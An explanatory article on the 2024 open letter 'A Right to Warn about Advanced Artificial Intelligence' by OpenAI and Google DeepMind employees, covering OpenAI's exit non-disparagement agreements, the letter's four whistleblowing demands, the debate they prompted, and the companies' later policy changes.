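# "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence": the 2024 open letter by AI company employees

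## The exit agreements that led to the letter, and who signed it

Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on 4 June 2024. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind is Google's central AI laboratory. Both are frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The signatories argue that such companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems, have little duty to share it, and cannot all be trusted to do so voluntarily. That leaves employees among the few people who can hold the companies to account. Their four demands are for the companies to let staff raise concerns about risk, inside the company and in public, without punishment.

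A set of employment contracts prompted the letter. Eighteen days earlier, the journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) had reported in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* that OpenAI made departing employees promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose pay they had already earned. In the letter, the signatories don't accuse any particular AI system of being dangerous, and they reveal no secrets.

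### Secrecy, criticism and equity

A confidentiality agreement, or non-disclosure agreement (NDA), is a contract not to reveal a company's non-public information. These contracts are routine in the technology industry, and some AI researchers have signed one just to visit an office or give a talk. A non-disparagement agreement is a contract not to criticise a company, even when the criticism is true and based on public information. It bars a former employee from writing, for example, that the company's published safety policy is weak, which a confidentiality agreement alone would allow.

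OpenAI's version put pressure on departing employees because of how the company pays people. Staff at technology startups often receive most of their compensation as equity, a stake in the company that vests in stages over their employment. Vested equity has already been earned, much like salary already paid out, and the employees in Piper's story had to sign to keep theirs. Companies sometimes offer a departing employee something extra for signing instead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom OpenAI fired in 2024, described an offer of roughly this kind, which Zvi Mowshowitz summarised in *OpenAI #8*, an instalment of a newsletter on AI. Aschenbrenner lost his job just before equity worth close to a million dollars would have vested. OpenAI offered him that equity, which he did not yet own, if he signed the exit papers, and he refused.

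Equity in a private company is also hard to turn into cash. It doesn't trade on a stock exchange, so holders wait, sometimes for a long time, for a tender offer, an organised sale in which they may sell some of their stake on terms the company controls. CNBC reporting quoted by Mowshowitz found at least two OpenAI tender offers in which former employees could sell at most $2 million of equity, while current staff could sell up to $10 million. In July 2026, a former OpenAI researcher named Ho, who had just started a company, told Fortune (2026) that he was still "stressing" about his locked-up OpenAI equity, which made up a huge proportion of his net worth.

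### How the exit procedure worked

When employees joined OpenAI, they signed paperwork that required them to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving or lose their vested units (OpenAI's form of equity). Few people thought much about this term. A general release ordinarily waives legal claims, which someone leaving on good terms has little reason to mind.

Employees learned what the release contained when they left. It was a long contract with a non-disparagement clause that had no end date, so anyone who signed it gave up criticizing OpenAI for life. A confidentiality clause covered the contract itself, so even acknowledging that the agreement existed would breach it. Breaching the agreement or refusing to sign it put the employee's vested equity at risk.

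On 22 May 2024, Piper published a second article in Vox, which included OpenAI documents and emails. The company's own rules gave departing employees 60 days to sign their exit papers, but in two of the cases she reviewed the papers expired after seven. When one employee asked for another week to review them, a company representative replied that the release had to be signed within seven days. Another employee, who wanted two more weeks, was warned that not signing "could impact your equity" and told that this was true for everyone. A week is very little time to find a lawyer, let alone get useful advice on such a contract.

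Most people signed. When one hired a lawyer instead, OpenAI stopped telling him that it could cancel his equity and told him that he would be ineligible for future tender offers unless he signed. He would still own his stake but have no practical way to turn it into money. The threat had a basis in the founding documents of the holding company that handles OpenAI's equity, which gave the company absolute discretion over who could sell in a tender offer and allowed it to reduce to zero the vested equity of anyone it dismissed.

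Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer whom Piper consulted, called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual". People who signed the agreement could not mention it, even to warn those who left after them, which helps to explain how the practice lasted from 2019 to 2024 without becoming public.

### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher to forecast AI progress, and his forecasts alarmed him. By June 2024 he saw a 50 per cent chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do anything a human can do with a computer at least as well, would arrive by 2027. He put the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70 per cent. In a New York Times interview that the NZ Herald reprinted, he said that in 2023 he had urged Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to "pivot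 to safety", and that Altman had claimed to agree but little changed. Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024.

OpenAI gave him the standard exit papers. From the wording and his exchanges with the company, he understood that he would lose his vested equity in 60 days if he did not sign. He and his wife decided that his freedom to speak later was worth more than the money. He told OpenAI that he thought the policy was unethical and that he would not sign. The company accepted this, and he left.

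Kokotajlo told the New York Times that the equity was worth roughly $1.7 million, while TIME put it at about $2 million. Earlier, on the forum LessWrong, a user called simeon_c had proposed that donors compensate Kokotajlo. He replied that the equity was hard to value but was probably at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth. He confirmed to another user that this meant the family had kept $15 for every $85 he gave up.

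By refusing, he remained free to criticise OpenAI, but he could not reveal what he had learned there because the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still bound him. He wrote on the forum that he wanted to keep the ability to criticise the company in future, but was unsure what he would want to say and a bit scared of media attention. He did not lose the equity, because OpenAI backed down within weeks.

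### Piper's articles and Altman's apology

Piper's first article appeared on 17 May 2024, the same week that OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the safety researcher Jan Leike resigned and outsiders were wondering why former staff said so little. After publication, an OpenAI spokesperson told her that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign their exit agreements. Piper asked whether this was a change of policy, as her sources understood it to be, and the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

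Altman apologised the next day. He wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back vested equity, that the exit papers should never have contained a provision about cancelling it, and that he was embarrassed: "i did not know this was happening and i should have." He added that the company was already fixing the papers and that any worried former employee could contact him.

The documents in Piper's second article made the claim of ignorance harder to accept. On 10 April 2023, Altman had signed the holding company's founding documents, which contained the 60-day condition, the power to reduce a dismissed employee's equity to zero, and control over tender offers. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a separation letter that plainly stated that the employee must sign a release to keep vested units. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement contract. In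 a leaked message to staff, Kwon acknowledged that the provision dated from 2019 and wrote that the team had caught it only about a month before.

Chief executives sign many long documents, and Altman may have left these to the lawyers and signed without reading them. But for his account to be true, a term that experts found extraordinary must have stayed in the company's papers for about five years without his noticing, even though other executives signed letters that spelled it out. OpenAI did not respond when Piper asked whether his statement contradicted his signature. Nobody has disproved his other claim, that the company never took equity back, but this is limited reassurance because nearly everyone complied, so OpenAI had no need to carry out its threat.

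### "Releasing" and "not intending to enforce"

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to its former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The company also said it would remove non-disparagement from its standard exit papers and release former staff from existing clauses, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". In a mutual clause, the company also promises not to criticise the employee. Piper understood that Sutskever had such a clause.

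The wording of the emails varied, and the differences have legal weight. OpenAI told Jeremy Schlatter, who worked there in 2017, before staff received equity, that it "is releasing you from any non-disparagement and non-solicitation provision". William Saunders, who left in February 2024, quoted an email in which OpenAI wrote that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement".

A release ends the obligation, so if the company later sued over a critical remark, the former employee could use the release as a defense. If the company only says it does not intend to enforce a clause, the clause stays in the contract, and the company or its future leaders could change their minds. A former employee who had relied on the email would have arguments against enforcement, but would have to be willing to go to court to make them.

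Schlatter's release was worded more firmly than Saunders's email but covered less. It applied to two clauses and not to the secrecy clause, so he was free to criticise OpenAI but apparently not to mention that he had ever been barred from doing so. He kept quiet until he had written to the company's human resources department and received permission. Saunders's email applied to the whole agreement, including the secrecy clause, but was only a statement of intent. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the AI evaluation group METR, noticed that her original agreement allowed changes only in writing signed by both parties. It was unclear to her whether an informal email could override that.

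OpenAI seems to have followed through on its retreat. Piper had been in touch with about half a dozen former employees before the emails went out, and all of them later told her that OpenAI had released them. She was confident that the company had retracted the contract widely, although people who had signed before 2019 sometimes had to ask. It was less clear whether OpenAI could still exclude former employees from tender offers. The company told Piper that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that "we don't expect that to change". One former employee wrote to ask whether the company would ever exclude people from a sale, and under what circumstances. He had not received an answer when CNBC reported on the matter in June.

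Barnes also doubted that the clause was the main thing keeping people quiet. She had assumed it did not cover reasonable, factual criticism, and fear of a financial penalty had never affected her decisions. In her experience, two things mattered more: ordinary confidentiality agreements, which ruled out any criticism based on inside knowledge, and informal pressures, such as a laboratory being less willing to collaborate in future. This is one person's account, and she was less exposed than most because she had sold her equity the year before. But it suggests why the signatories still published a letter in June, after OpenAI had already backed down on non-disparagement.

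### Lessig and the wage argument

Lawrence Lessig, a professor at Harvard Law School, had represented Frances Haugen, who leaked internal documents from Facebook. After the first Vox article, he offered Kokotajlo his services for free. Kokotajlo accepted, and when other former employees contacted him, he gave them Lessig's name. Lessig told Gazetteer SF that by mid-June he had 15 former OpenAI employees as clients, five more than a week earlier.

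He argued that vested options count as wages under California law, and that an employer cannot withhold wages a departing worker has already earned to extract a new promise. By this reasoning, a company's requirement that departing workers sign a non-disparagement agreement to receive their vested equity should be invalid, and former employees should keep both the equity and the freedom to speak.

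OpenAI could have argued that the equity had always been conditional, because staff accepted the 60-day condition when they joined. But the joining papers mentioned only a "general release", and an employee could fairly say that agreeing to waive legal claims is different from agreeing to lifelong silence. OpenAI withdrew the threat before a court had to decide the question. Barnes had also received legal advice that the agreement was unlikely to be enforceable as a whole. Still, an employee with a week to decide and most of their savings at stake could not safely rely on a good legal argument. Lessig said that even after the apology his clients worried about liability if they spoke, and that he was considering both litigation and legislation.

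### The thirteen signatories

Seven people signed by name. Five of them, including Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI. Saunders had been a research engineer on the company's "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Jacob Hilton had studied how models trained on human feedback learn to exploit it, and by 2024 had moved to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Carroll Wainwright had worked on training language models to follow instructions, and Daniel Ziegler on early experiments in training them from human preferences. The other two were Ramana Kumar, a former safety researcher at Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of neural networks. Nanda still worked at Google DeepMind when he signed and had previously worked at Anthropic.

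Six more people signed anonymously, four of them then at OpenAI and two formerly. Nanda was therefore the only person to sign under his own name while employed at one of the two companies, and no current OpenAI employee did so. Kokotajlo said that the anonymous signatories feared retaliation. The four then at OpenAI were a small fraction of its workforce, and the letter does not show what the rest thought.

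Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter but did not sign it. Bengio and Hinton are pioneers of deep learning, the technique behind current AI systems. Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote a standard textbook on AI.

Nanda said that he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employers. He wrote that he signed because any laboratory trying to build AGI must prove itself worthy of public trust, and a robust right to blow the whistle is a first step towards that. He also wanted to show that the letter was not only about OpenAI.

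Hilton's reasons were more practical. AI companies reassure the public mainly through voluntary commitments, and outsiders have no good way to tell whether a company is keeping them. He cited OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for testing models for dangerous abilities. He thought it was well drafted, but that commercial pressure might leave the teams applying it too little time to do the work properly. An employee who saw this happen could complain only to the company itself. Going public would breach confidentiality, and under OpenAI's earlier joining agreements that was grounds for dismissal "for cause", which could make the employee lose their vested equity. Hilton gave OpenAI credit for dropping that term, but pointed out that the company could still fire people and sue them.

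### What the signatories did next

Saunders testified before the US Senate in September 2024. Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development and is best known for its April 2025 scenario "AI 2027".

That same month Kokotajlo, Hilton, Saunders and Wainwright joined eight other former OpenAI employees in asking to be heard in a lawsuit against the company by Elon Musk, a co-founder who accused it of betraying its nonprofit mission. Lessig filed the group's proposed amicus brief, a submission from people who are not parties to a case. They objected to OpenAI's plan to restructure its business. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight* (2025) quotes their central claim that removing the nonprofit's controlling role "would fundamentally violate its mission". They also argued in the brief, according to NBC San Diego, that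 the change would breach the trust of employees and donors who had joined or supported OpenAI because of its commitments.

The exit agreements came up again in the filing. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) reported a declaration by one of the twelve, Todor Markov, who called Altman "a person of low integrity" and said he had lied to employees about how much he knew of the non-disparagement agreements. Markov had since moved to Anthropic, a competitor, but he also held a large part of his savings in OpenAI equity and told Goldman that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. His declaration does not settle what Altman knew. OpenAI's old exit agreements prohibited this kind of statement. OpenAI did not comment on what Markov said about Altman, and replied that its nonprofit was not going anywhere.

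Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the brief, writing that it contained factual assertions and did not help her with the legal issues she had to decide at that stage. Less than two weeks after the filing, Hilton and Kokotajlo also signed an open letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the restructuring. *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (Goldman, 2025) lists Hinton, Russell and Lessig among the other signatories. Musk's suit reached trial in Oakland in spring 2026. An advisory jury took two hours to find that he had filed too late, and Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed his claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026).

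## The four demands and the dispute over confidential information

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* says that frontier AI companies have non-public information about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how likely different harms are. The harms it lists range from deeper inequality and misinformation to a loss of control over AI systems that ends in human extinction. The signatories argue that the companies have strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight, and that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" won't change this. OpenAI's nonprofit board was the best-known structure of that kind.

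In June 2024 the companies had only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments, and none to share it with civil society, so the signatories count on employees to hold the companies to account, at least until governments oversee them effectively. But confidentiality agreements stop employees from raising a concern with anyone except the company that may be causing it. Ordinary whistleblower law offers little help, because it focuses on illegal acts and many of the risks are not yet regulated.

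Lawyers have largely agreed with the last premise. California's main whistleblower statute protects only people who report a violation of a law or regulation, according to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* by LawAI, a legal think tank. Only a few states also protect warnings about a "substantial and specific danger", according to the *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders at AI companies.

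OpenAI disputed the premise that its staff had nowhere to raise concerns. It pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline", and The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI* also mentions regular question-and-answer sessions with the board and office hours with company leaders. Daniel Ziegler, one of the letter's organisers, told the Associated Press in a report carried by Newsday that he had not been afraid to speak up internally when he worked at OpenAI between 2018 and 2021. But he worried that the race to sell AI products had since put pressure on companies to disregard the risks.

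It was harder to tell whether the contracts kept anything important from the public. Daniel Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the New York Times was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. In Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, the journalist Casey Newton found little substance in the charges but said confidentiality agreements might be the reason. Outsiders can't easily distinguish employees who know of serious dangers but can't mention them from those who have little to reveal.

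In *The Open Letter*, the computer scientist Kristian Hammond wrote that he had expected warnings about bias, misinformation and loss of control, and found it "baffling" that the signatories wrote about contracts. He thought they should speak out at once and accept the consequences. Kokotajlo himself said on a podcast, according to Gazetteer SF, that nobody needs OpenAI's secrets to understand the dangers of AGI. That is a fair point about general dangers, such as the possibility that AI may become uncontrollable, but it usually takes an insider to report that a company skipped a safety test it had promised to run.

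### What counts as confidential

The four demands cover different kinds of information, and much of the later argument depends on the boundaries between these kinds. William Saunders gives working definitions in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. A risk-related concern is an argument that a system is causing harm now or could cause it in the future. Confidential information is any non-public information about a company. Trade secrets are confidential information that would help another organisation replicate the company's systems, reducing the company's competitive advantage. A record of an internal argument about safety is therefore confidential, but usually not a trade secret.

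Saunders calls the demands principles rather than laws, and expects that anyone who implements them will need to work out more details. His test is whether employees and the public can tell that a company is broadly respecting them.

### Criticism without losing equity

The first demand is that a company not make or enforce any agreement that prohibits risk-related criticism, and not punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit". Employees could then share their opinions with anyone and discuss public information, without the company having to give up any secrets. The company would lose the kind of leverage that OpenAI's exit agreements had created.

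"Hindering" is broader than "cancelling", so under the commitment a company also could not exclude critics from its tender offers. Saunders complained that OpenAI had still not said whether it would exclude them.

The protection also covers only vested equity, so a company could dismiss a critic shortly before a large grant vested without breaking this promise. Because it covers only criticism about risk, a company could keep a clause against other criticism, and former employees would have to guess whether a remark about a chief executive's honesty, for example, counted as risk-related.

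### An anonymous route past management

The second demand is for a "verifiably anonymous process" through which current and former employees can raise concerns with the company's board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. "Verifiably" means that employees can check for themselves that the process hides their identity. Employees could share any confidential information relevant to their concern, and the recipients would keep it confidential.

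Saunders wants all the recipients to get the report at the same time, because company leaders have an incentive to play down problems and an employee who trusted them could have used the normal channels. In his example of a good process, an imaginary company, AICorp, lets staff report anonymously to every board member, an official at a relevant regulator, and a technical expert at a government body with no regulatory power. In his bad example, AICorp's whistleblower phone line goes to a single board member, who can identify callers and suppress anything embarrassing.

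The independent organisation matters most where no regulator has the right expertise. It would have to protect the company's secrets without depending on the company's goodwill, and the company would lose control over who learns of a problem and when. Saunders hopes the organisation would be credible enough to announce, without giving details, that it had received several confidential concerns and thought the company was behaving irresponsibly on some issue.

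The hotline OpenAI introduced in April 2024 offered less than the letter demanded. OpenAI's compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handled reports of possible legal or policy violations, and could share certain issues with the board's audit committee. Employees could stay anonymous, but company staff decided whether a report went any further.

Even a well-built process could fail. If only four people worked on a safety test, a detailed report about it would narrow its source to those four, however good the software was. An employee could also abuse the process. Saunders gives the example of someone who submits trade secrets unrelated to any concern in the hope that they will leak. A later service called Third Opinion avoids that problem by handling no confidential information. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, insiders can use it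 to seek advice anonymously through an open-source tool that they reach with Tor, a browser that conceals a user's location. The advice can help them decide whether a concern is serious, but the service doesn't deliver evidence to a board or a regulator.

### Aschenbrenner's security memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that OpenAI had punished him for going to its board. He said that in 2023 he wrote an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) or its key algorithms. He showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of company leaders, who mostly called it helpful. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent it to a couple of board members.

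According to Aschenbrenner, the board then pressed the company's leaders about security, and the leaders were very unhappy with him. Human resources gave him an official warning, and someone there told him that it was racist to worry about Chinese espionage. When OpenAI fired him in spring 2024, it told him that the memo was why this was "a firing and not a warning".

OpenAI told employees that it had fired Aschenbrenner for leaking. He said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document about future safety and security measures, which he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback after removing a sensitive detail. When he asked what was confidential in it, the company cited a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028. He considered that harmless, because OpenAI had already announced a four-year plan for its work on controlling superhuman AI. He also said the company accused him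 of not being forthcoming during its investigation and objected to his conversations with outsiders about policy. He conceded that he had not always been diplomatic and that OpenAI had no obligation to keep him.

OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment for Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* in June. A month later it replied to the New York Times, whose article The Star reprinted as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). Spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said the company appreciated the concerns the employee had raised and that raising them "did not lead to his separation". CryptoSlate quoted more of the reply, in which Bourgeois disputed his description of OpenAI's security, particularly of a breach that the company had reported to its board before he joined.

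The two sides may have been talking about different breaches. The Times described one from early 2023, in which a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details from employees' discussions of its technology. If OpenAI told its board about that breach before Aschenbrenner arrived, it can't be the incident that came a few weeks after his memo. According to a footnote to Patel's transcript, an item previously linked there was also not the incident Aschenbrenner meant. OpenAI's reply about the breach may therefore not bear on his story, and its flat denial about his dismissal leaves only two conflicting accounts.

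An anonymous process might have spared him the warning, though it might not have helped much, because several people had already read the memo and would have guessed who sent it. But if an independent organisation had also received a copy, it could at least have judged whether he was right about security.

### Speaking publicly while keeping trade secrets

The third demand is for a "culture of open criticism", in which employees may also raise their concerns publicly as long as they protect the company's trade secrets and other intellectual property. They could disclose confidential information related to a concern if it is not a trade secret. Saunders imagines a company whose staff openly say at work that they don't care whether its AI systems make fair decisions. Repeating this outside the company would reveal nothing about how the technology works, but an ordinary confidentiality agreement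 forbids it. A company that accepted the demand could no longer keep embarrassing facts private just because they are internal.

Saunders again uses AICorp as an example. The company encourages employees to post publicly once a month about how their work on safety systems is going, "warts and all". Saunders supports this unless AICorp quietly reprimands anyone who posts something negative, because then the public sees only praise. He also thinks AICorp would be wrong to fire someone over a research paper that criticises the AI industry using only public information. He doesn't support an employee who uses the monthly post to complain about her manager, because her complaint is unrelated to the systems she is building.

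How much employees could disclose depends on what counts as a trade secret, which the letter does not define. Under Saunders's definition, a trade secret has to help someone replicate a system. The legal definition, as LawAI gives it, is wider and covers information that derives economic value from being secret and that the company takes reasonable steps to protect. A company could argue that a bad safety result fits the legal definition, since customers might leave if they heard about it. If the company's lawyers decide what counts, the exception could block most of the disclosures the demand is meant to allow.

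The exception may also be too narrow, because it covers intellectual property but makes no separate provision for hazardous information. A trick that gets a chatbot to help with a biological weapon might have no commercial value and still be dangerous to publish. LawAI similarly argues that a law protecting every disclosure could help hostile governments or criminals copy a dangerous capability.

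### Publication as a last resort

Under the fourth demand, a company would not retaliate against employees who publish risk-related confidential information "after other processes have failed". Saunders reads this as covering all confidential information related to a concern, including trade secrets. The company would give up its power to fire or sue someone for a disclosure that breaks their contract.

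Saunders gives the example of Eve, an AICorp employee who reports a concern through the company's anonymous process. AICorp's policy gives it 30 days to tell her how it will address the problem. Eve hears nothing in that time and then talks to a reporter, keeping the confidential information she shares to a minimum. Saunders thinks AICorp should not punish her.

In the contrasting case, AICorp has an anonymous process, but Eve doesn't try it and instead posts a rant on Twitter that includes the company's intellectual property. The demand does not protect her, because no process has failed.

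Real cases would often fall in between. AICorp might answer on day 29 that it has looked into the concern and disagrees. The signatories do not define failure, so Eve would have to decide whether a polite refusal counts as failure. Saunders writes that companies should not retaliate against anyone who tells the public that the process has failed, which suggests he would give her the benefit of the doubt.

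The demand also includes a temporary clause under which employees "should retain their freedom to report their concerns to the public" until there is an adequate process that reaches the board, regulators and an independent organisation. Once that process exists, they should use it first. OpenAI's hotline did not reach all three, so the clause would have applied there from the day the letter appeared. The letter adds that any report should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, but until an adequate process existed, only the employee would judge what was necessary.

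### Trust inside the companies

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI told the signatories that they were making a serious error. In the exchange that followed, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, Achiam agreed that whistleblower protections have to exist in some form. But he argued that disclosing a frontier company's confidential information can be dangerous even when the motive is good, and that the letter's policy would give safety staff "carte blanche" to reveal secrets "at will", guided only by their own judgement.

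He was also worried about trust. He said the companies' leaders had for years allowed and even supported public talk about AI catastrophe, as long as staff did not share confidential information. If safety researchers reserved the right to publish it, product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings, and the people most likely to recognise a danger would be less likely to hear about it.

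The signatories ultimately wanted an employee to report internally and wait before speaking out, so "at will" describes that arrangement poorly. Achiam's objection is stronger against the temporary clause, which requires no internal report. He would have preferred a policy that allowed only discussions of risk "without confidential material". That would also rule out much of the third demand, because an employee still couldn't mention an internal conversation that revealed nothing about the technology. Mowshowitz doubted that confidentiality was the only limit on what staff could say, since current OpenAI employees did not talk in public as though it were.

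Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues had invited her into discussions about product launches to hear her ethical concerns. They knew she might delay or stop a launch, but they trusted her to be reasonable and did not want to go ahead if there was a serious problem. Her account is good evidence that colleagues will include a safety researcher who might obstruct a launch, but it comes from one person at one company and concerns objections raised internally. Achiam's colleagues might welcome an argument before a launch and still avoid someone who could later take their documents to a reporter.

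Saunders and Ziegler defended the fallback as a way to get companies to build a fair process. A company could otherwise ignore anonymous reports without consequence. The fallback gives it a strong reason to answer Eve within 30 days, and if it always deals with concerns fairly, nobody should ever need to go to the press. The temporary clause applies the same pressure earlier, because a company can end it by setting up an adequate process. Ziegler had also described a limited freedom to speak out, telling CNN that employees should be able to do so "in targeted ways", according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*.

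The company has to agree to the fallback first, which weakens this defence. A company that doesn't want an independent body looking at its problems is unlikely to promise not to punish people who go to the newspapers. The signatories had themselves argued that voluntary action by the companies was not enough.

Mowshowitz thought the first three demands should be uncontroversial, though he wished the signatories luck with the third. He rejected Achiam's "carte blanche" reading but thought the fourth demand went too far. He did not believe any company's promise not to retaliate, and he expected the threat of disclosure to do a lot of damage. He saw warning in an extreme case as a duty rather than a right. He argued that the employee should break the rules and accept the consequences, and that others could decide later whether to soften them.

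He distinguished between firing an employee, taking away their equity and suing them for damages, and thought it highly reasonable to ask companies at least not to sue or blacklist someone for sounding the alarm. The letter's fourth demand rules out all retaliation. A narrower version would let AICorp fire Eve but not bankrupt her. His proposal would probably reduce careless leaks, but the public would hear only from employees willing to sacrifice their careers. The signatories wrote the letter because they thought too few people were able to do that.

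Mowshowitz preferred a regulator that could receive the information in confidence. LawAI similarly suggests that, if companies fear for their trade secrets, legislation could protect only reports to a secure government office. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) explains that the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill introduced in 2025, would protect warnings about serious dangers made inside a company or to appropriate government officials, but probably not disclosures to the media or watchdog groups. Under the bill, Eve would be protected if she took her concern to the government, before or after her 30 days, but probably not if she called the reporter.

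## What OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did in response

OpenAI's reply did not address the open letter's four demands. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, spokeswoman Lindsey Held told the New York Times that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial given the significance of this technology". A Google spokesman declined to comment. Anthropic had not replied when the Washington Post ran Verma and Tiku's *Current and former AI employees warn of the technology’s dangers*.

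The three companies have since changed some of their contracts and reporting channels, but none has published a policy that adopts all four principles. They have done the most on the first principle, which concerns criticism, and the least on the fourth, which concerns publishing confidential information.

### Contracts and equity

In May 2024 OpenAI released some former employees from their non-disparagement agreements and told others only that it did not intend to enforce them. After five senators wrote to Sam Altman on 22 July, Jason Kwon went further, replying on 31 July that OpenAI had voided these provisions for all current and former employees. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan described this reply in a letter to Altman (Office of Senator Warren, 2024).

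Kwon's "all" may have been too broad. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, published their answers to a survey in *Whistleblowing policies* (2025). OpenAI answered that it had no non-disparagement clauses except in mutual agreements. Either Kwon's statement left out those agreements or OpenAI signed them later. The company added that its confidentiality clauses could still affect some public disclosures, but not internal reports or reports to regulators.

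OpenAI's published policy on raising concerns doesn't mention tender offers. It forbids "any adverse action" against people for using their rights under the policy, which might include excluding a critic from a sale. But the policy covers former employees only in the European Union, and former employees were the people most worried about tender offers. Elsewhere, it covers only people who still work for OpenAI.

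Anthropic had also used non-disparagement agreements, but co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on LessWrong in 2024 that the company had never tied them to vested equity. It had included them in severance agreements by default and began removing them that June. He said Anthropic would not enforce the old clauses against anyone raising safety concerns, and that people who had signed were free to say so. He first described some of the agreements as "unclear" about whether signers could disclose them. After a former employee replied that theirs explicitly forbade this, McCandlish wrote that Anthropic was not claiming it had never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement.

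Anthropic has since turned most of this into a standing commitment. In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its rules for managing catastrophic risks, the company promises not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. Any non-disparagement clause it does offer must leave people free to raise those concerns and to disclose that the clause exists. This is close to the letter's first demand, and goes beyond it in letting people disclose the clause. The promise is voluntary, and Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company.

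Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute in a survey that its agreements limit public disclosure but not reports to the company or regulators. The survey question covered confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses together, so the answer does not show whether Google restricts criticism based on public information.

### The letters from Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Altman about OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements on 1 August 2024. Warren and Trahan sent their letter a week later. They asked how many reports OpenAI's hotline had received, how many had reached the board, and whether the company had penalised anyone for making one. They also asked whether the handbook or an employee's contract would prevail if the two conflicted. Kwon had told the senators that the handbook allowed reports to any government agency, but that permission would mean little if a contract could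 override it.

OpenAI (2026) partly answers that last question by describing the company's ban on revealing trade secrets as "subject to the right to make protected disclosures", which suggests that legally protected reports take priority over the ban. The company's published policies contain no figures on how many people have used the hotline or what happened to them.

Warren and Trahan wrongly wrote that the open letter's signatories had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly". The letter addresses its requests to the whole industry, contains no such statement, and mentions OpenAI only in the list of signatories. The phrase resembles Daniel Kokotajlo's personal statement, published the same day as the letter, that he had resigned "after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly".

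Warren and Trahan also noted in their letter that Microsoft had reversed its denial of Kokotajlo's complaint about GPT-4 in Bing, and that the tests took place in India before OpenAI's safety board had approved the model. His complaint was correct, but an outsider who believed Microsoft's first denial would have dismissed it.

### Who receives an anonymous report

In October 2024, OpenAI became the first frontier AI company to publish its whistleblowing rules, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). That first version was of limited use to employees worried about a danger that broke no rule. OpenAI treated complaints about research plans or product launches as disagreements over business decisions and referred them to the teams responsible for the subject. A complaint that a launch was rushed might therefore have gone to the team in charge of that launch.

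OpenAI replaced this policy in January 2026 with a longer one that has a separate category for AI safety concerns. The category covers any good-faith concern that the company's technology could cause harm, even if nobody has broken a rule, which makes it about as broad as the letter's "risk-related concerns". Staff can report a concern to the Compliance team directly or through the anonymous Integrity Line, which the team also manages. Compliance reviews it with subject experts. They may conclude that the right people are already dealing with the decision, or they may escalate the concern to senior leaders, an internal safety advisory group or the board's safety committee. The board therefore hears of a concern only if someone below it passes it on, which is why William Saunders had wanted board members to receive reports at the same time as everyone else.

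The new policy also sets deadlines, but only for misconduct reports. OpenAI aims to acknowledge such a report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, it promises only to tell the employee when the review is over, and it states that the review is not a formal investigation. Eve, the imaginary employee in Saunders's example, would have no fixed date after which she could say the process had failed.

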